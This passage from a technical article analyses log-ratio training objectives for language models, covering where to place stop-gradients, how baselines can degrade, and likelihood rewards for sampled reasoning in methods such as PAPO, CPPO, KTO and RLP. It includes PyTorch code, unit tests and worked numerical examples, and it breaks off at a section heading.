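Several follow-ups change how the two predictions enter training. *SIVA-RL* (Tang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) puts an explicit stop-gradient on the full-image prediction rather than on the baseline, which is the prediction from the altered image. Its separation loss can therefore directly change only the baseline, and is meant to widen the gap that way.

Two things limit this. First, the loss switches off once the estimated divergence, averaged over a response, reaches 0.05. If every token's probability fell by the same proportion, that would be a drop of about 28 percent with the altered image. Second, the loss applies only to questions that the model usually gets right with the intact image and less often with the altered one. To find these questions, a frozen copy of the current model answers each question with both images before each update. Where the alteration makes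 little difference, a second loss keeps the two predictions close.

On the nine scores that Wang and colleagues used, this raised the 3-billion-parameter GRPO model from 47.92 to 53.89, compared with 49.92 for PAPO. A deliberate, capped shift of the baseline is evidently compatible with good results. But the stop-gradient was not tested separately, and the runs began with 200 steps of PAPO's separation term, so the gain cannot be attributed to any one of these choices.

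*CPPO* (Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) attributes PAPO's instability to its unbounded divergence. It also objects that PAPO applies the divergence term to wrong answers, which can reinforce a misreading of the image. Its replacement compares the model's predictions from the original image, a harmlessly altered copy (slightly rotated, for instance) and a copy that has lost most of its content. The loss falls as the original prediction moves closer to the harmless copy's and further from the damaged copy's.

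The loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient fades. With the temperature set to 1, the gradient is about 5 percent of its maximum once the damaged copy is 3 nats further away than the harmless one. The method also applies the loss only to responses with above-average rewards, and only to the half of their tokens whose entropy rises most when the image loses its content. The published loss has no stop-gradient on any of the three predictions, so it limits baseline degradation but does not prevent it.

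In a comparison on the same training data, the 3-billion model averaged 37.8 percent with GRPO, 38.1 with PAPO and 40.0 with CPPO. PAPO's advantage over GRPO shrank to 0.3 points on this different set of tests. CPPO was also less sensitive to its weight. In a smaller experiment on geometry problems, doubling its best weight cut the average from 38.6 to 35.2, still above plain GRPO's 34.7. The two methods' losses differ in scale, so the same weight does not mean the same strength in both.

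Another group of methods uses the divergence to decide how much each token counts, instead of maximising it. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes the divergence between predictions with and without the image at every token, compresses it to a score between 0 and 1, and scales that token's reward signal by the score. Before a final rescaling that keeps the total constant, a token with a score of 0.2 counts half as much as usual and one with a score of 1 counts three times as much. Huang's *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* restricts updates to the tokens that depend most on the image. *Escape the Language Prior* (2026) applies similar weights to audio and detaches them, so that the gradient flows only through the probability of the sampled token. When the divergence is used this way, a worse baseline can still distort the weights,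 but no gradient directly trains the baseline to get worse.

*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) trains in the opposite direction, pulling the prediction from an altered prompt toward the one from the clean prompt, and also uses a stop-gradient. With either kind of method, the divergence alone does not show which prediction is changing, so a training run needs other measurements.

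### A diagnostic procedure

Four checks can separate better use of the information from a worse baseline.

1. **Log both terms on held-out text.** Choose real examples of x, c and y that the model does not train on, and record the conditioned log-likelihood and the baseline separately at each checkpoint. The text must stay the same throughout, since text that the model writes itself changes as the model changes. If the baseline uses a masked image, the mask should stay the same too.

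2. **Compare each term with the starting model.** As with the two-weight model, this shows how much of the rise each side contributed. Taking the difference for each text before averaging removes most of the noise from some texts being harder than others.

3. **Rescore the model's outputs with a fixed outside model.** Let the trained model write new responses with the extra information present, and have a model that takes no part in training score them with and without it. The outside model's baseline cannot degrade. If its log-ratio rises too, the responses themselves have come to depend more on the information. If only the trained model's own log-ratio rises, the change is probably in how it scores text. The outside model has to understand the information, or it will miss real improvements. The same idea can test whether sampled reasoning helps a reader other than the model that wrote it.

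4. **Test the model without the extra information.** For a model trained on written principles, that means ordinary prompts with no principles in them. For an image model, it means text questions and questions with damaged images.

The last check requires a comparison with the starting model, because accuracy without the information can be high or low for reasons other than the training. Tang and colleagues took 906 questions that a model had answered correctly with the intact image and found that it still answered 32.2 percent correctly when the image was entirely black. Rezaei and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before any of this training, and its average score fell from 42.1 to 26.3 percent when they masked most of each image. A trained model that scored well below 26.3 percent on the same masked images would have lost an ability the original had.

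Wang and colleagues ran a version of this check on models that had not collapsed. They added images of pure noise to text-only questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro. The 7-billion-parameter PAPO model scored 50.55 percent, against 50.76 for GRPO, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 40.74, against 39.34 for GRPO. At moderate weights, PAPO did not noticeably harm performance without a useful image. The check does not cover questions with partly masked images, which are the input to PAPO's baseline.

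The following table uses invented numbers to show how the four checks work together. Three runs start from the same model, and in each the log-ratio doubles from 0.30 to 0.60 nats per token.

| Invented measurements | Start | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned log-likelihood per token | −1.20 | −0.92 | −1.19 | −1.60 |
| Baseline per token | −1.50 | −1.52 | −1.79 | −2.20 |
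| Log-ratio per token | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Outside model's log-ratio on new outputs | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy with the information | 55% | 63% | 55% | 38% |
| Accuracy without the information | 40% | 40% | 31% | 17% |

Run A learned to use the information. Its conditioned prediction accounted for 0.28 of the 0.30 nats, its outputs also depended more on the information when measured with the outside model, and its predictions without the information became no less accurate.

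Run B's score rose by 0.30 nats, and 0.29 of that came from the baseline getting worse. Without the information, the model now gives the correct text about 25 percent less probability per token. Its accuracy with the information stayed at 55 percent.

In run C both predictions got worse, but the log-ratio rose because the baseline fell by 0.70 nats while the conditioned prediction fell by only 0.40. Even the usual accuracy test would reveal the decline, but the log-ratio alone would not.

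These measurements show which side moved, but not always why. Training on mathematics can make a model worse at predicting other kinds of text even if the objective contains no log-ratio. A control run with the same data and rewards but no log-ratio term would show how much of the decline comes from ordinary training. If the baseline also fell by 0.10 nats in the control, only 0.19 of run B's 0.29-nat decline could be attributed to the log-ratio term. For PAPO, the natural control is plain GRPO. MikeWangWZHL's repository links to final checkpoints of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, so outside researchers could run most of these checks without repeating the training.

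## Where to put the stop-gradient and what remains of the objective

Suppose training maximises some function f of the log-ratio, written Δ, and a stop-gradient detaches the baseline. The chain rule then gives

∇ f(Δ) = f′(Δ) · ∇ log p(y|x,c).

The direction of the update comes only from the conditioned log-likelihood. The baseline affects the update only through f′(Δ), a number that sets the size of the step for this text, so the baseline's remaining influence depends on f.

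### Plain subtraction

The simplest choice is f(Δ) = Δ:

```
score = cond - base.detach()
```

Here f′ is 1 everywhere, so the gradient is ∇ log p(y|x,c), the same as in ordinary maximum-likelihood training on text y with the information c in the context. Two runs, one with the baseline and one without, will therefore take identical steps throughout if they start from the same weights and see the same texts in the same order. This also holds for an optimiser that rescales gradients by their history, such as Adam, because the histories match. Replacing the baseline with zero or a random number would change the logged score but not the trained model. The baseline could still have an indirect effect if, for example, someone used the score to decide when to stop training.

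In the two-weight model, with a = ln 3 and b = −ln 3, the gradient is now 0.5 for both weights. One step of size 1 takes a to 1.599 and b to −0.599. The table compares ten such steps with the earlier run without a stop-gradient.

| Steps | Conditioned, no stop-gradient | Baseline, no stop-gradient | Log-ratio, no stop-gradient | Conditioned, baseline detached | Baseline, baseline detached | Log-ratio, baseline detached |
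|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.562 | 0.206 | 1.003 | 0.731 | 0.355 | 0.723 |
| 2 | 0.582 | 0.154 | 1.331 | 0.823 | 0.418 | 0.677 |
| 5 | 0.551 | 0.043 | 2.552 | 0.914 | 0.521 | 0.563 |
| 10 | 0.507 | 0.0035 | 4.966 | 0.954 | 0.602 | 0.460 |

One step with the stop-gradient improves the conditioned prediction by 0.380 nats, compared with 0.117 without it. The log-ratio rises by only 0.030 nats, because the update to the shared weight b also improves the baseline by 0.350 nats. Without the stop-gradient, the log-ratio rises ten times as much, mostly because the baseline gets worse.

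After ten steps with the stop-gradient, both predictions are much better, but the log-ratio between them is lower than at the start. Maximum likelihood rewards the model for predicting y, whether it does so by using c or by learning that y is common. If the purpose was to make the model depend more on c, plain subtraction with a stop-gradient fails to serve it, because it keeps the model from scoring well by getting worse but no longer specifically rewards using c.

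When the model itself has sampled the text y from p(y|x,c), the gradient of log p(y|x,c) is the score function, which averages to zero over such samples, so the updates have no consistent direction.

This mistake occurs in practice with a related quantity. Reinforcement learning often penalizes a model for drifting from a frozen reference model, using log π(y) − log π_ref(y), where π is the trained model and y is a sample from it. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that differentiating this difference as a loss removes the reference from the gradient, since the reference does not depend on the trained weights. The remaining gradient averages to zero. In a small experiment meant to pull a model toward its reference, the divergence between them grew, probably because the updates were only noise.

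*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested the same loss by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics. Several runs became unstable, and the stable ones performed about as well as runs with no penalty.

The correction that Tang and Munos give is to detach the whole difference and multiply it by the log-probability:

```
loss = (logp - logp_ref).detach() * logp
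```

The reference matters again because it now sets the size and sign of each update. A log-ratio used as a reward works the same way.

### A detached baseline inside a nonlinear function

A curved f also makes the detached baseline matter. A common choice is the negative log-sigmoid, which training minimises:

```
loss = -logsigmoid(cond - base.detach())
```

Each text gets the ordinary maximum-likelihood gradient multiplied by the derivative of log σ(Δ), which is

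σ(−Δ) = p(y|x) / [p(y|x) + p(y|x,c)].

A log-ratio of 0 gives a weight of 0.5, a log-ratio of 0.693 gives 0.333, and a log-ratio of 3 gives 0.047. At −3, where the information makes the text much less likely, the weight is 0.953. Training therefore concentrates on texts that the information does not yet help to predict and gives little weight to those it already helps with. The weight only changes the step size for a single text, but across a dataset it changes which texts influence the model most.

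The weight is about the same whether the model has not learned to use the information or the information is irrelevant. When a text is paired with a useless instruction, the log-ratio stays near zero and the weight stays near 0.5, so the model keeps learning the text while the instruction contributes nothing.

The log-ratio also grows with length, so a text of 100 tokens that gains only 0.03 nats per token already has a log-ratio of 3. Dividing the log-ratio by the length, or multiplying it by a small constant, prevents long texts from dropping out of training too early.

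Without the stop-gradient, the same weight would multiply the gradient pushing the baseline down. The baseline would degrade more slowly as the log-ratio grew, but it would not stop degrading.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a detached quantity in preference training. It trains a model on responses labelled desirable or undesirable. For each response, it takes the log-probability under the trained model minus that under a reference model, subtracts a reference point z₀, and passes the result through a sigmoid. The reference point estimates how far the trained model has moved from the reference model overall. No gradient flows through z₀, so it can only change how strongly each response counts.

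Setting z₀ to zero lowered accuracy from 53.5 to 49.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 52.6 to 49.0 percent on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Replacing the sigmoid with a straight line lowered BBH accuracy to 6.1 percent. The straight line removes z₀ from the gradient, but it also keeps pushing against undesirable responses at full strength, which is probably the larger cause of the drop.

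KTO uses a plain sigmoid, whose derivative σ(Δ)σ(−Δ) approaches zero in both directions, so responses that already score very well or very badly get little weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that giving little weight to the badly scored responses protects against wrong labels but can also leave difficult examples unlearned. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) suggests that this failure to learn difficult examples explains KTO's weaker results in that paper's experiments, and prefers the log-sigmoid because its derivative approaches zero on one side only. In the KTO paper's tests, however, a log-sigmoid scored 11.0 points lower on GSM8K and 9.4 lower on BBH. The better choice may depend on how many of the badly scored examples are mislabelled.

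### Thresholds and filters

Filtering gives each text a weight of either 0 or 1. Training on the texts whose log-ratio exceeds a threshold is maximum-likelihood training on a selected dataset, and the baseline matters because it helps determine which texts are selected.

Researchers who train models on long documents use both filters and smooth weights. Here the extra information c is the distant part of the document, and the baseline is a prediction from a short stretch of recent text. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) gives an example from *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, where the name Melquíades returns after 10,000 tokens. The model's loss on the name's first token, "Mel", is 4.84 nats with the short context and 3.76 with the long one, and the difference of 1.08 indicates that the token depends on distant text. The word "one" in the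 same sentence is about as hard to predict, but its losses differ by only 0.14, so it gets a small weight.

Helm and colleagues treat the weights as constants and use the absolute difference, so tokens that the long context makes less likely also count more. When they extended Llama-3 8B from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of context, uniform weights gave an average of 67.12 on long-context tests. With a baseline from the same trained weights, smooth weighting gave 67.57 and a filter gave 68.45. However, the filter had the lowest accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU, at 60.24 percent, compared with 62.92 for smooth weights and 63.44 for uniform ones.

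Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, combine a threshold with a smooth weight. They train models that compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size and often fail to retrieve details from it. Their method compares the prediction from the full context with one from a window of at most 512 tokens:

```
delta = (logp_full - logp_short).detach()
use   = (delta > 1) & (short_length >= 128)
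w     = where(use, minimum(exp(delta), 5), 1)
loss  = -(w * logp_full).sum() / w.sum()
```

A token gets extra weight only if the longer context raises its log-probability by more than one nat and the short window already holds at least 128 tokens. Its weight is then between 2.7 and 5. The baseline requires one more forward pass and no gradients. Using this weighting for the last fifth of training raised question-answering accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points across four architectures. Dropping the extra weight for tokens below the threshold kept retrieval about as good and reduced the increase in ordinary prediction loss from 0.087 to 0.033 nats.

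The rule directs attention almost opposite to the log-sigmoid:

| Log-ratio (nats) | Log-sigmoid | Plain sigmoid | Lindqvist and Orvieto |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 0.693 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.231 | 0.178 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 5 |

The weights in the last column, shown before the division by the total weight, are larger for tokens where the model already uses the distant text. Lindqvist and Orvieto note a drawback of this, which is that a token gets no extra weight if the model has not yet learned to use its distant cue. The log-sigmoid gives such a token a high weight, but it also gives a high weight to tokens that have no cue.

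The stop-gradient is essential for smooth weights like these. If we ignore the cap and the division by the total, the loss is −w log p with w = p/q, where p is the full-context probability and q is the short-context one. If gradients also flow through w, training can lower the loss by lowering w. As a function of p, the loss is proportional to −p ln p, which has its maximum at p = 1/e ≈ 0.37. For any token below that probability, gradient descent would make the full-context prediction worse. A hard threshold doesn't have this problem, because a yes-or-no comparison passes no gradient.

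Filters are also useful for measurement alone. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) selects tokens that a fixed reference model predicts with a log-probability above −2 and for which it gains more than 2 nats from the long context. It then compares other models on those 3,920 tokens. No model is trained on the selection rule, so training cannot degrade the baseline that the rule uses.

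Given these results, the objection that a detached baseline is pointless holds only for plain subtraction. There the baseline is a measurement that doesn't affect training, so anyone who wants maximum-likelihood training can skip the second pass. In a weight or a filter, the detached baseline changes what the model learns from the same data, but it still doesn't directly reward a wider gap. Training on any selected text raises its conditioned likelihood, whether or not the improvement depends on c.

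### The stop-gradient on the wrong side

Detaching the conditioned term instead takes only a small slip:

```
score = cond.detach() - base
```

Detaching the conditioned term by mistake leaves the gradient −∇ log p(y|x), which pushes the baseline down without pushing the conditioned prediction up. This mistake is easy to make when the code minimises `base - cond` and the programmer remembers the rule as "detach the second term".

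In the two-weight model, a gets no gradient and b gets −0.75. One step gives the following results for the four possible placements.

| Detached term | Change in a | Change in b | Conditioned probability | Baseline | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +0.50 | −0.25 | 0.562 | 0.206 | 1.003 |
| Baseline | +0.50 | +0.50 | 0.731 | 0.355 | 0.723 |
| Conditioned term | 0 | −0.75 | 0.321 | 0.136 | 0.858 |
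| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

Detaching the wrong term lowers the conditioned probability from 0.500 to 0.321, yet it raises the log-ratio more than the correct placement does. Choosing between the placements by log-ratio would therefore favor the one that makes both predictions worse.

Lowering a probability can be a legitimate goal, as in unlikelihood training. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) combines this with ordinary training on the correct tokens. SIVA-RL deliberately detaches the full-image prediction, but it caps the effect and applies it only to selected questions. The coding error has no such limits and often lowers the probability of correct text.

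### When the loss stops measuring progress

In each of these placements, the updates do not follow the gradient of the logged objective. With plain subtraction, they follow the gradient of the conditioned log-likelihood. With the stop-gradient on the wrong side, they follow the gradient of the negative baseline. With a detached baseline inside a log-sigmoid, the update may not be the gradient of any function.

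The two-weight model can show this last point. For a smooth function of a and b, the derivative of the a-gradient with respect to b must equal the derivative of the b-gradient with respect to a. Under the detached log-sigmoid both weights receive the same update,

g = σ(−Δ) · [1 − σ(a + b)].

At the starting point, g changes at a rate of −0.056 as b rises and −0.139 as a rises. The two rates differ, so no function has g as its gradient in both directions, and there is no hidden score that every small step must raise.

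The loss can therefore fall while the model gets worse, as with the wrong-side error, or rise while the model improves. In the ten-step table, the negative log-ratio of the detached version rises from −0.693 to −0.460 while the conditioned probability increases from 0.500 to 0.954.

Shah and colleagues warn that updates that are not the gradient of the desired objective lead to the wrong optimum, and that updates that are not the gradient of any function may be unstable even near a good solution. In their tests, one setting with a biased gradient for the drift penalty caused partial or complete collapse at every penalty strength. Another biased setting trained stably but gave worse final results than the unbiased gradient.

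A stop-gradient can sometimes lead to a better value of the full objective even though it biases the gradient. *A Probabilistic Formulation of Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2020) trains one network to infer hidden text and another to reconstruct the original from it. It compared placing a stop-gradient between the networks with two standard methods that let the reconstruction loss train the first network. The stop-gradient reached a better value of the full objective, probably because its updates were much less noisy. This comparison was possible because the objective was evaluated separately from the updates. For a log-ratio, logging both terms on held-out text serves the same purpose.

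### A unit test and common coding mistakes

Checking the gradients of the weights does not show whether the baseline is detached. The conditioned pass uses the same weights, so their gradients are nonzero either way. The test has to look at the outputs of the baseline pass. In PyTorch, random numbers can stand in for the log-probabilities of eight texts:

```
cond = torch.randn(8, requires_grad=True)
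base = torch.randn(8, requires_grad=True)
loss_fn(cond, base).backward()

assert base.grad is None or base.grad.abs().max() == 0
assert cond.grad is not None and (cond.grad < 0).all()
```

The first assertion fails if any gradient reaches the baseline. The second checks that raising each conditioned log-likelihood lowers the loss, so it catches both a stop-gradient on the wrong side and a reversed sign. With a filter, some texts correctly get a gradient of zero, so the second assertion must allow zeros.

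This test assumes that `loss_fn` does the detaching. If the training code computes the baseline under `no_grad` instead, the test would reject correct code. A test on the full model covers both designs. For plain subtraction, its gradients must match those of maximum likelihood:

```
params = list(model.parameters())
g1 = torch.autograd.grad(score(model, x, c, y), params)
g2 = torch.autograd.grad(logprob(model, y, x + c), params)
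assert all(torch.allclose(u, v) for u, v in zip(g1, g2))
```

For a nonlinear f and a single text, `g2` must first be multiplied by f′(Δ). JAX's guide checks its value-learning example in the same way, by computing the update from the formula and comparing it with the one from automatic differentiation. Dropout should be off during the test because it makes two passes through the same model differ.

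Several lines of code look like a stop-gradient on the baseline but do something else:

```
base.detach()                         # result discarded; base is unchanged
base = logprob(theta, y, sg(x))       # detaches the input, not the weights
score = sg(cond - base)               # leaves nothing to differentiate
model.eval()                          # does not turn off gradients
for p in model.parameters():
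    p.requires_grad = False           # also stops the conditioned pass
```

The first fails because `detach` returns a new tensor. The new tensor shares memory with the original, as PyTorch warns, so changing it in place, for example by subtracting its mean, changes both. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* notes that people often mistake evaluation mode for a way to turn off gradients because of its name.

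PyTorch's `inference_mode` is faster than `no_grad` but too strict for computing the baseline, because PyTorch does not allow tensors created in it to enter calculations that record gradients, and the baseline has to enter one. PyTorch also adds each new gradient to the one already stored in `.grad`, so a test that calls `backward` twice without clearing `.grad` can report a gradient left over from the first call.

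## When the log-ratio is the reward for sampled reasoning

In the objectives above, the extra information c came from outside the model, as an instruction, an image or an earlier part of a document. A reasoning model generates c itself, by sampling a passage of reasoning (a "thought") after reading the context x and before predicting the text y. The log-ratio can then be used as a reward for the thought, and the stop-gradient serves a different purpose.

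### The gradient of a reward that depends on the weights

Let π(c|x) be the probability of thought c, and R(c) its reward. The average reward J is the sum of π(c|x) · R(c) over all possible thoughts. The usual derivation of the score-function gradient holds R fixed. Here the same weights determine both π and R, so the product rule gives

∇J = average over sampled thoughts of [ R(c) · ∇ log π(c|x) + ∇R(c) ].

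The score-function term makes well-rewarded thoughts more probable, and the direct gradient, ∇R(c), changes how much reward a given thought earns. If R is the log-ratio and nothing is detached, the direct gradient contains −∇ log p(y|x), which causes baseline degradation. A stop-gradient on the baseline removes this term and leaves a direct gradient of ∇ log p(y|x,c), which is maximum-likelihood training on y after the model's own thought. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) uses the plain log-probability of a reference answer and compares its direct gradient to supervised fine-tuning.

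A small example has one weight for each term. Before opening a letter, a model writes one of two thoughts. One notes that the letter is formal and raises the probability of "Dear" to 0.5. The other is beside the point and leaves it at the baseline of 0.25. The formal thought has probability σ(w), and "Dear" has probability σ(v) after it, with both weights starting at zero. The irrelevant thought earns nothing, so the average reward is

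J = σ(w) · [ln σ(v) − ln 0.25].

Its derivative with respect to w is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.173, which comes from the score-function term. Its derivative with respect to v is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which comes from the direct gradient.

### The sign trap

Automatic differentiation cannot pass through the sampling of a thought, so programmers write a surrogate, a loss whose gradient gives the update they want. The common surrogate is −log π(c|x) · R(c), with R held constant. If R keeps its gradient, the product rule adds −log π(c|x) · ∇R(c) to the gradient of the loss. Log-probabilities are negative, so the factor in front of ∇R(c) is positive and gradient descent pushes R down.

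In the letter example, log π is ln 0.5 = −0.693, and v receives an average update of 0.5 × (−0.693) × 0.5 = −0.173 instead of the correct +0.25. Longer thoughts make the error worse. A thought of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5 has log π = −50, so the mistaken term is 50 times as large as the correct one and has the opposite sign. If the baseline also keeps its gradient, this bug raises the baseline and lowers the conditioned prediction, which is the reverse of baseline degradation.

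The direct term must be added separately or dropped:

```
loss = -logpi * R                  # wrong: pushes R down
loss = -logpi * R.detach()         # score-function term only
loss = -logpi * R.detach() - R     # both terms
```

Kwiatkowski and colleagues prove that the last version gives the gradient of the average reward.

Many implementations replace log π with a ratio, the thought's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The ratio is positive and starts at 1, so an undetached R contributes the direct gradient with the correct sign. A missing `detach` can therefore be harmless in code that uses the ratio but ruinous in code that uses log π.

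### How RLP trains on the log-ratio

Hatamizadeh and colleagues apply this kind of reward to ordinary pretraining text in a method called RLP. One training step works as follows.

1. Choose one random position in a document. The text before it is x, and the token that actually follows is y.
2. Sample G thoughts from the current model. The usual setting is 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each.
3. Compute the log-ratio of y for each thought, using a moving-average baseline, which comes from a copy of the model whose weights slowly follow the trained ones. Treat the results, r₁ to r_G, as constant rewards.
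4. Compute the group-relative advantage of each thought, A_i = G/(G−1) · (r_i − r̄), where r̄ is the group's mean reward.
5. Change the probabilities of the thought's tokens in proportion to A_i, with a limit on how far one update can move each of them.

RLP passes no gradient through the prediction of y and includes no ordinary next-token loss in training, so it drops the direct gradient entirely. In the letter example, it would change w but not v. In a real network, the predictions can still change because the same weights generate both the thoughts and the predictions.

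Dropping the direct gradient weakens one of the paper's proofs. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that their update is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average reward, so small steps raise the reward in expectation. Their derivation leaves out ∇R, so it holds only if the weights do not affect the rewards. A numerical example in the appendix also leaves out how the weights affect the rewards. It follows four thoughts through three updates, during which the best thought's reward rises from −0.30 to +0.05. The update rule determines how the thoughts' probabilities change, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose the reward values themselves.

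### What RLP achieved

The table gives average scores in percent. Post-training means the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for every model in a row.

| Model | Without RLP | Continued pretraining | With RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 30.32 | 30.85 | 36.03 |
| The same, after post-training | 39.34 | 39.90 | 42.51 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 42.81 | – | 61.32 |
| The same, after post-training | 65.31 | – | 68.09 |

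The Qwen averages are wrong because they include a mathematics average that divides the sum of five scores by six. Dividing by five gives overall averages of 31.9, 32.9 and 38.1 before post-training, which leaves the order unchanged. Most of RLP's lead over continued pretraining comes from science and general knowledge. Continued pretraining lowered accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU from 50.1 to 42.0 percent, while RLP raised it to 56.1. The corrected mathematics averages are close, at 36.9 and 38.1.

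For Nemotron, RLP used 250 million tokens on a checkpoint already trained on 19.8 trillion, while the comparison model continued training to 20 trillion. The 18.5-point gap between the two models shrank to 2.8 points after post-training, so much of the early gap may come from a habit of reasoning before answering, which post-training also teaches.

Sampling 16 thoughts takes a lot of compute, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared RLP with continued pretraining at matched compute. They counted every generated token as a training token, which gave continued pretraining 6 billion tokens and RLP 170 million. The starting model averaged 34.19 on a set of tests. Continued pretraining raised the average to 38.04, and RLP raised it to 43.36. This way of counting favors continued pretraining, because generating a token takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on one.

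Another experiment compared RLP with RPT, an earlier method that rewards a thought only if it leads to exactly the right next token. With the same training data, RLP averaged 43.35 and RPT 41.69. These experiments support training on thoughts with a graded reward, but none tests whether the reward needs a no-thought baseline.

### The baseline cancels

Let s_i be the conditioned log-likelihood after thought i, and b the baseline. The reward is r_i = s_i − b, and the group's mean reward is s̄ − b. Substituting both into the advantage gives

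A_i = G/(G−1) · [(s_i − b) − (s̄ − b)] = G/(G−1) · (s_i − s̄).

The baseline depends only on x and y, so it is the same for every thought in the group and drops out.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues use the rewards −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30 in their illustration. In the table, the baseline starts at an assumed probability of 0.25, or −1.386 nats, and then falls by one nat.

| Thought | Conditioned log-likelihood | Reward, baseline −1.386 | Reward, baseline −2.386 | Advantage in either case |
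|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.186 | −0.80 | 0.20 | −0.333 |
| 2 | −1.986 | −0.60 | 0.40 | −0.067 |
| 3 | −1.886 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.067 |
| 4 | −1.686 | −0.30 | 0.70 | 0.333 |

With the lower baseline, four thoughts that hurt the prediction appear to help it, and the mean reward rises from −0.55 to 0.45. The update stays the same because it depends on the rewards only through the advantages, which don't change. Setting the baseline to zero, which leaves the conditioned log-likelihood as the reward, wouldn't change the update either. The published algorithm therefore trains on the plain log-likelihood of the next token, compared across thoughts, and the moving-average copy affects only the training log.

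RLP therefore can't reinforce making the baseline worse. The update also doesn't depend on whether thinking beats not thinking. If all the thoughts in a group make the prediction worse, training reinforces the least harmful one. Hatamizadeh and colleagues reasonably defend this by arguing that it still raises the average reward. But the model can't skip the thought, because the algorithm requires at least one token.

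### What the authors say about the baseline

In the appendix, Hatamizadeh and colleagues give the baseline a larger role. They write that it "prevents artificial reward inflation", because a spurious gain disappears as the moving average catches up, and only real improvement produces lasting positive advantages. This is true of the logged reward but can't be true of the advantages, which, as they note in the same passage, add up to zero in every group. Whenever the thoughts in a group score differently, at least one of them gets a positive advantage, whatever the baseline is. In their summary of the method on NVIDIA's project page, they likewise write that the moving baseline stabilises training and ensures meaningful credit assignment.

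They also respond to the worry that a model could game the reward by degrading the baseline. They argue that the copy can only get worse if the trained model gets worse first, which the conditioned term of the reward would penalise immediately. The worry is unfounded for this algorithm, but the penalty is weaker than they suggest. If the model's predictions get worse by the same amount after every thought, the drop in reward also cancels, because only differences in reward between thoughts affect the weights.

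In one experiment, four speeds for the moving average gave overall scores between 38.82 and 39.54, with the best at the chosen speed. The algebra implies that the speed cannot influence training if the code follows the published algorithm, in which case the spread of 0.7 points is chance. If the speed does influence training, the code must do something else, such as normalising rewards across different documents. A run with the baseline set to zero would settle the question, but the published ablations vary the number of thoughts, their length, the penalty for drifting from a reference model and the speed of the average.

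Hatamizadeh and colleagues also report that the trained model predicts ordinary text better. Its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, fell from 5.83 to 4.48 on the Wikipedia collection Wikitext-103. If the model made these predictions without thoughts, its baseline improved during training. But the researchers credit the thoughts for the gain, so the figures may measure prediction with thoughts.

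### Likelihood rewards with no baseline

If the baseline cancels, a plain likelihood reward should work without one, and several methods omit it. *GeneralThinker* (2026) replaces the answer in a sampled response with the correct one and uses the correct answer's log-likelihood as the reward. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), NOVER ranks the responses in a group by the perplexity of the reference answer. Subtracting the same baseline from every response would not change that ranking. The same survey cautions that subtracting a baseline does not identify a causal effect of the reasoning. For example, a thought might help because of its format or length rather than its argument.

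Kwiatkowski and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They trained two models with 3 billion weights each on mathematics problems, using as the reward either the log-probability of the reference answer or the correctness of sampled answers. Their advantage is each thought's reward minus the mean reward of the other thoughts in its group, which is algebraically the same as RLP's formula. The table gives accuracy in percent when the model always picks its most likely next token.

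| Model and problem set | Starting model | Reward for correct answers | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, MATH | 17.1 | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, MATH | 21.2 | 55.9 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.2, DeepScaleR | 10.1 | 28.6 | 32.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, DeepScaleR | 14.0 | 38.3 | 37.9 |

The log-probability reward did worse than the correctness reward when the models sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities. On MATH, Llama got 34.7 percent right with the log-probability reward and 41.4 percent with the correctness reward. But Llama trained with the log-probability reward gave the reference answers much higher probabilities, with a perplexity of 2.2 against 13.9. A model trained this way spreads some probability over other plausible answers, which lowers its accuracy under random sampling.

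With long answers, such as written proofs, the thoughts nearly vanished. Llama's average thought shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, and the model predicted proofs no better than one given ordinary fine-tuning without thoughts. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, longer thoughts went with lower answer probabilities, and the model predicted answers better directly after the question than after its own thought. A log-ratio against a no-thought baseline would therefore have started negative on average. But subtracting that baseline would not have changed the outcome, because they computed advantages by comparing thoughts only with one another.

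Penalties for short thoughts kept the thoughts longer but made the predictions worse. When the model was first taught to predict answers after thoughts, its thoughts settled at 100 to 200 tokens and its predictions were about as good as those from ordinary fine-tuning. According to the paper, another group got past that level with a related reward and about ten times as much training.

### When the baseline would matter

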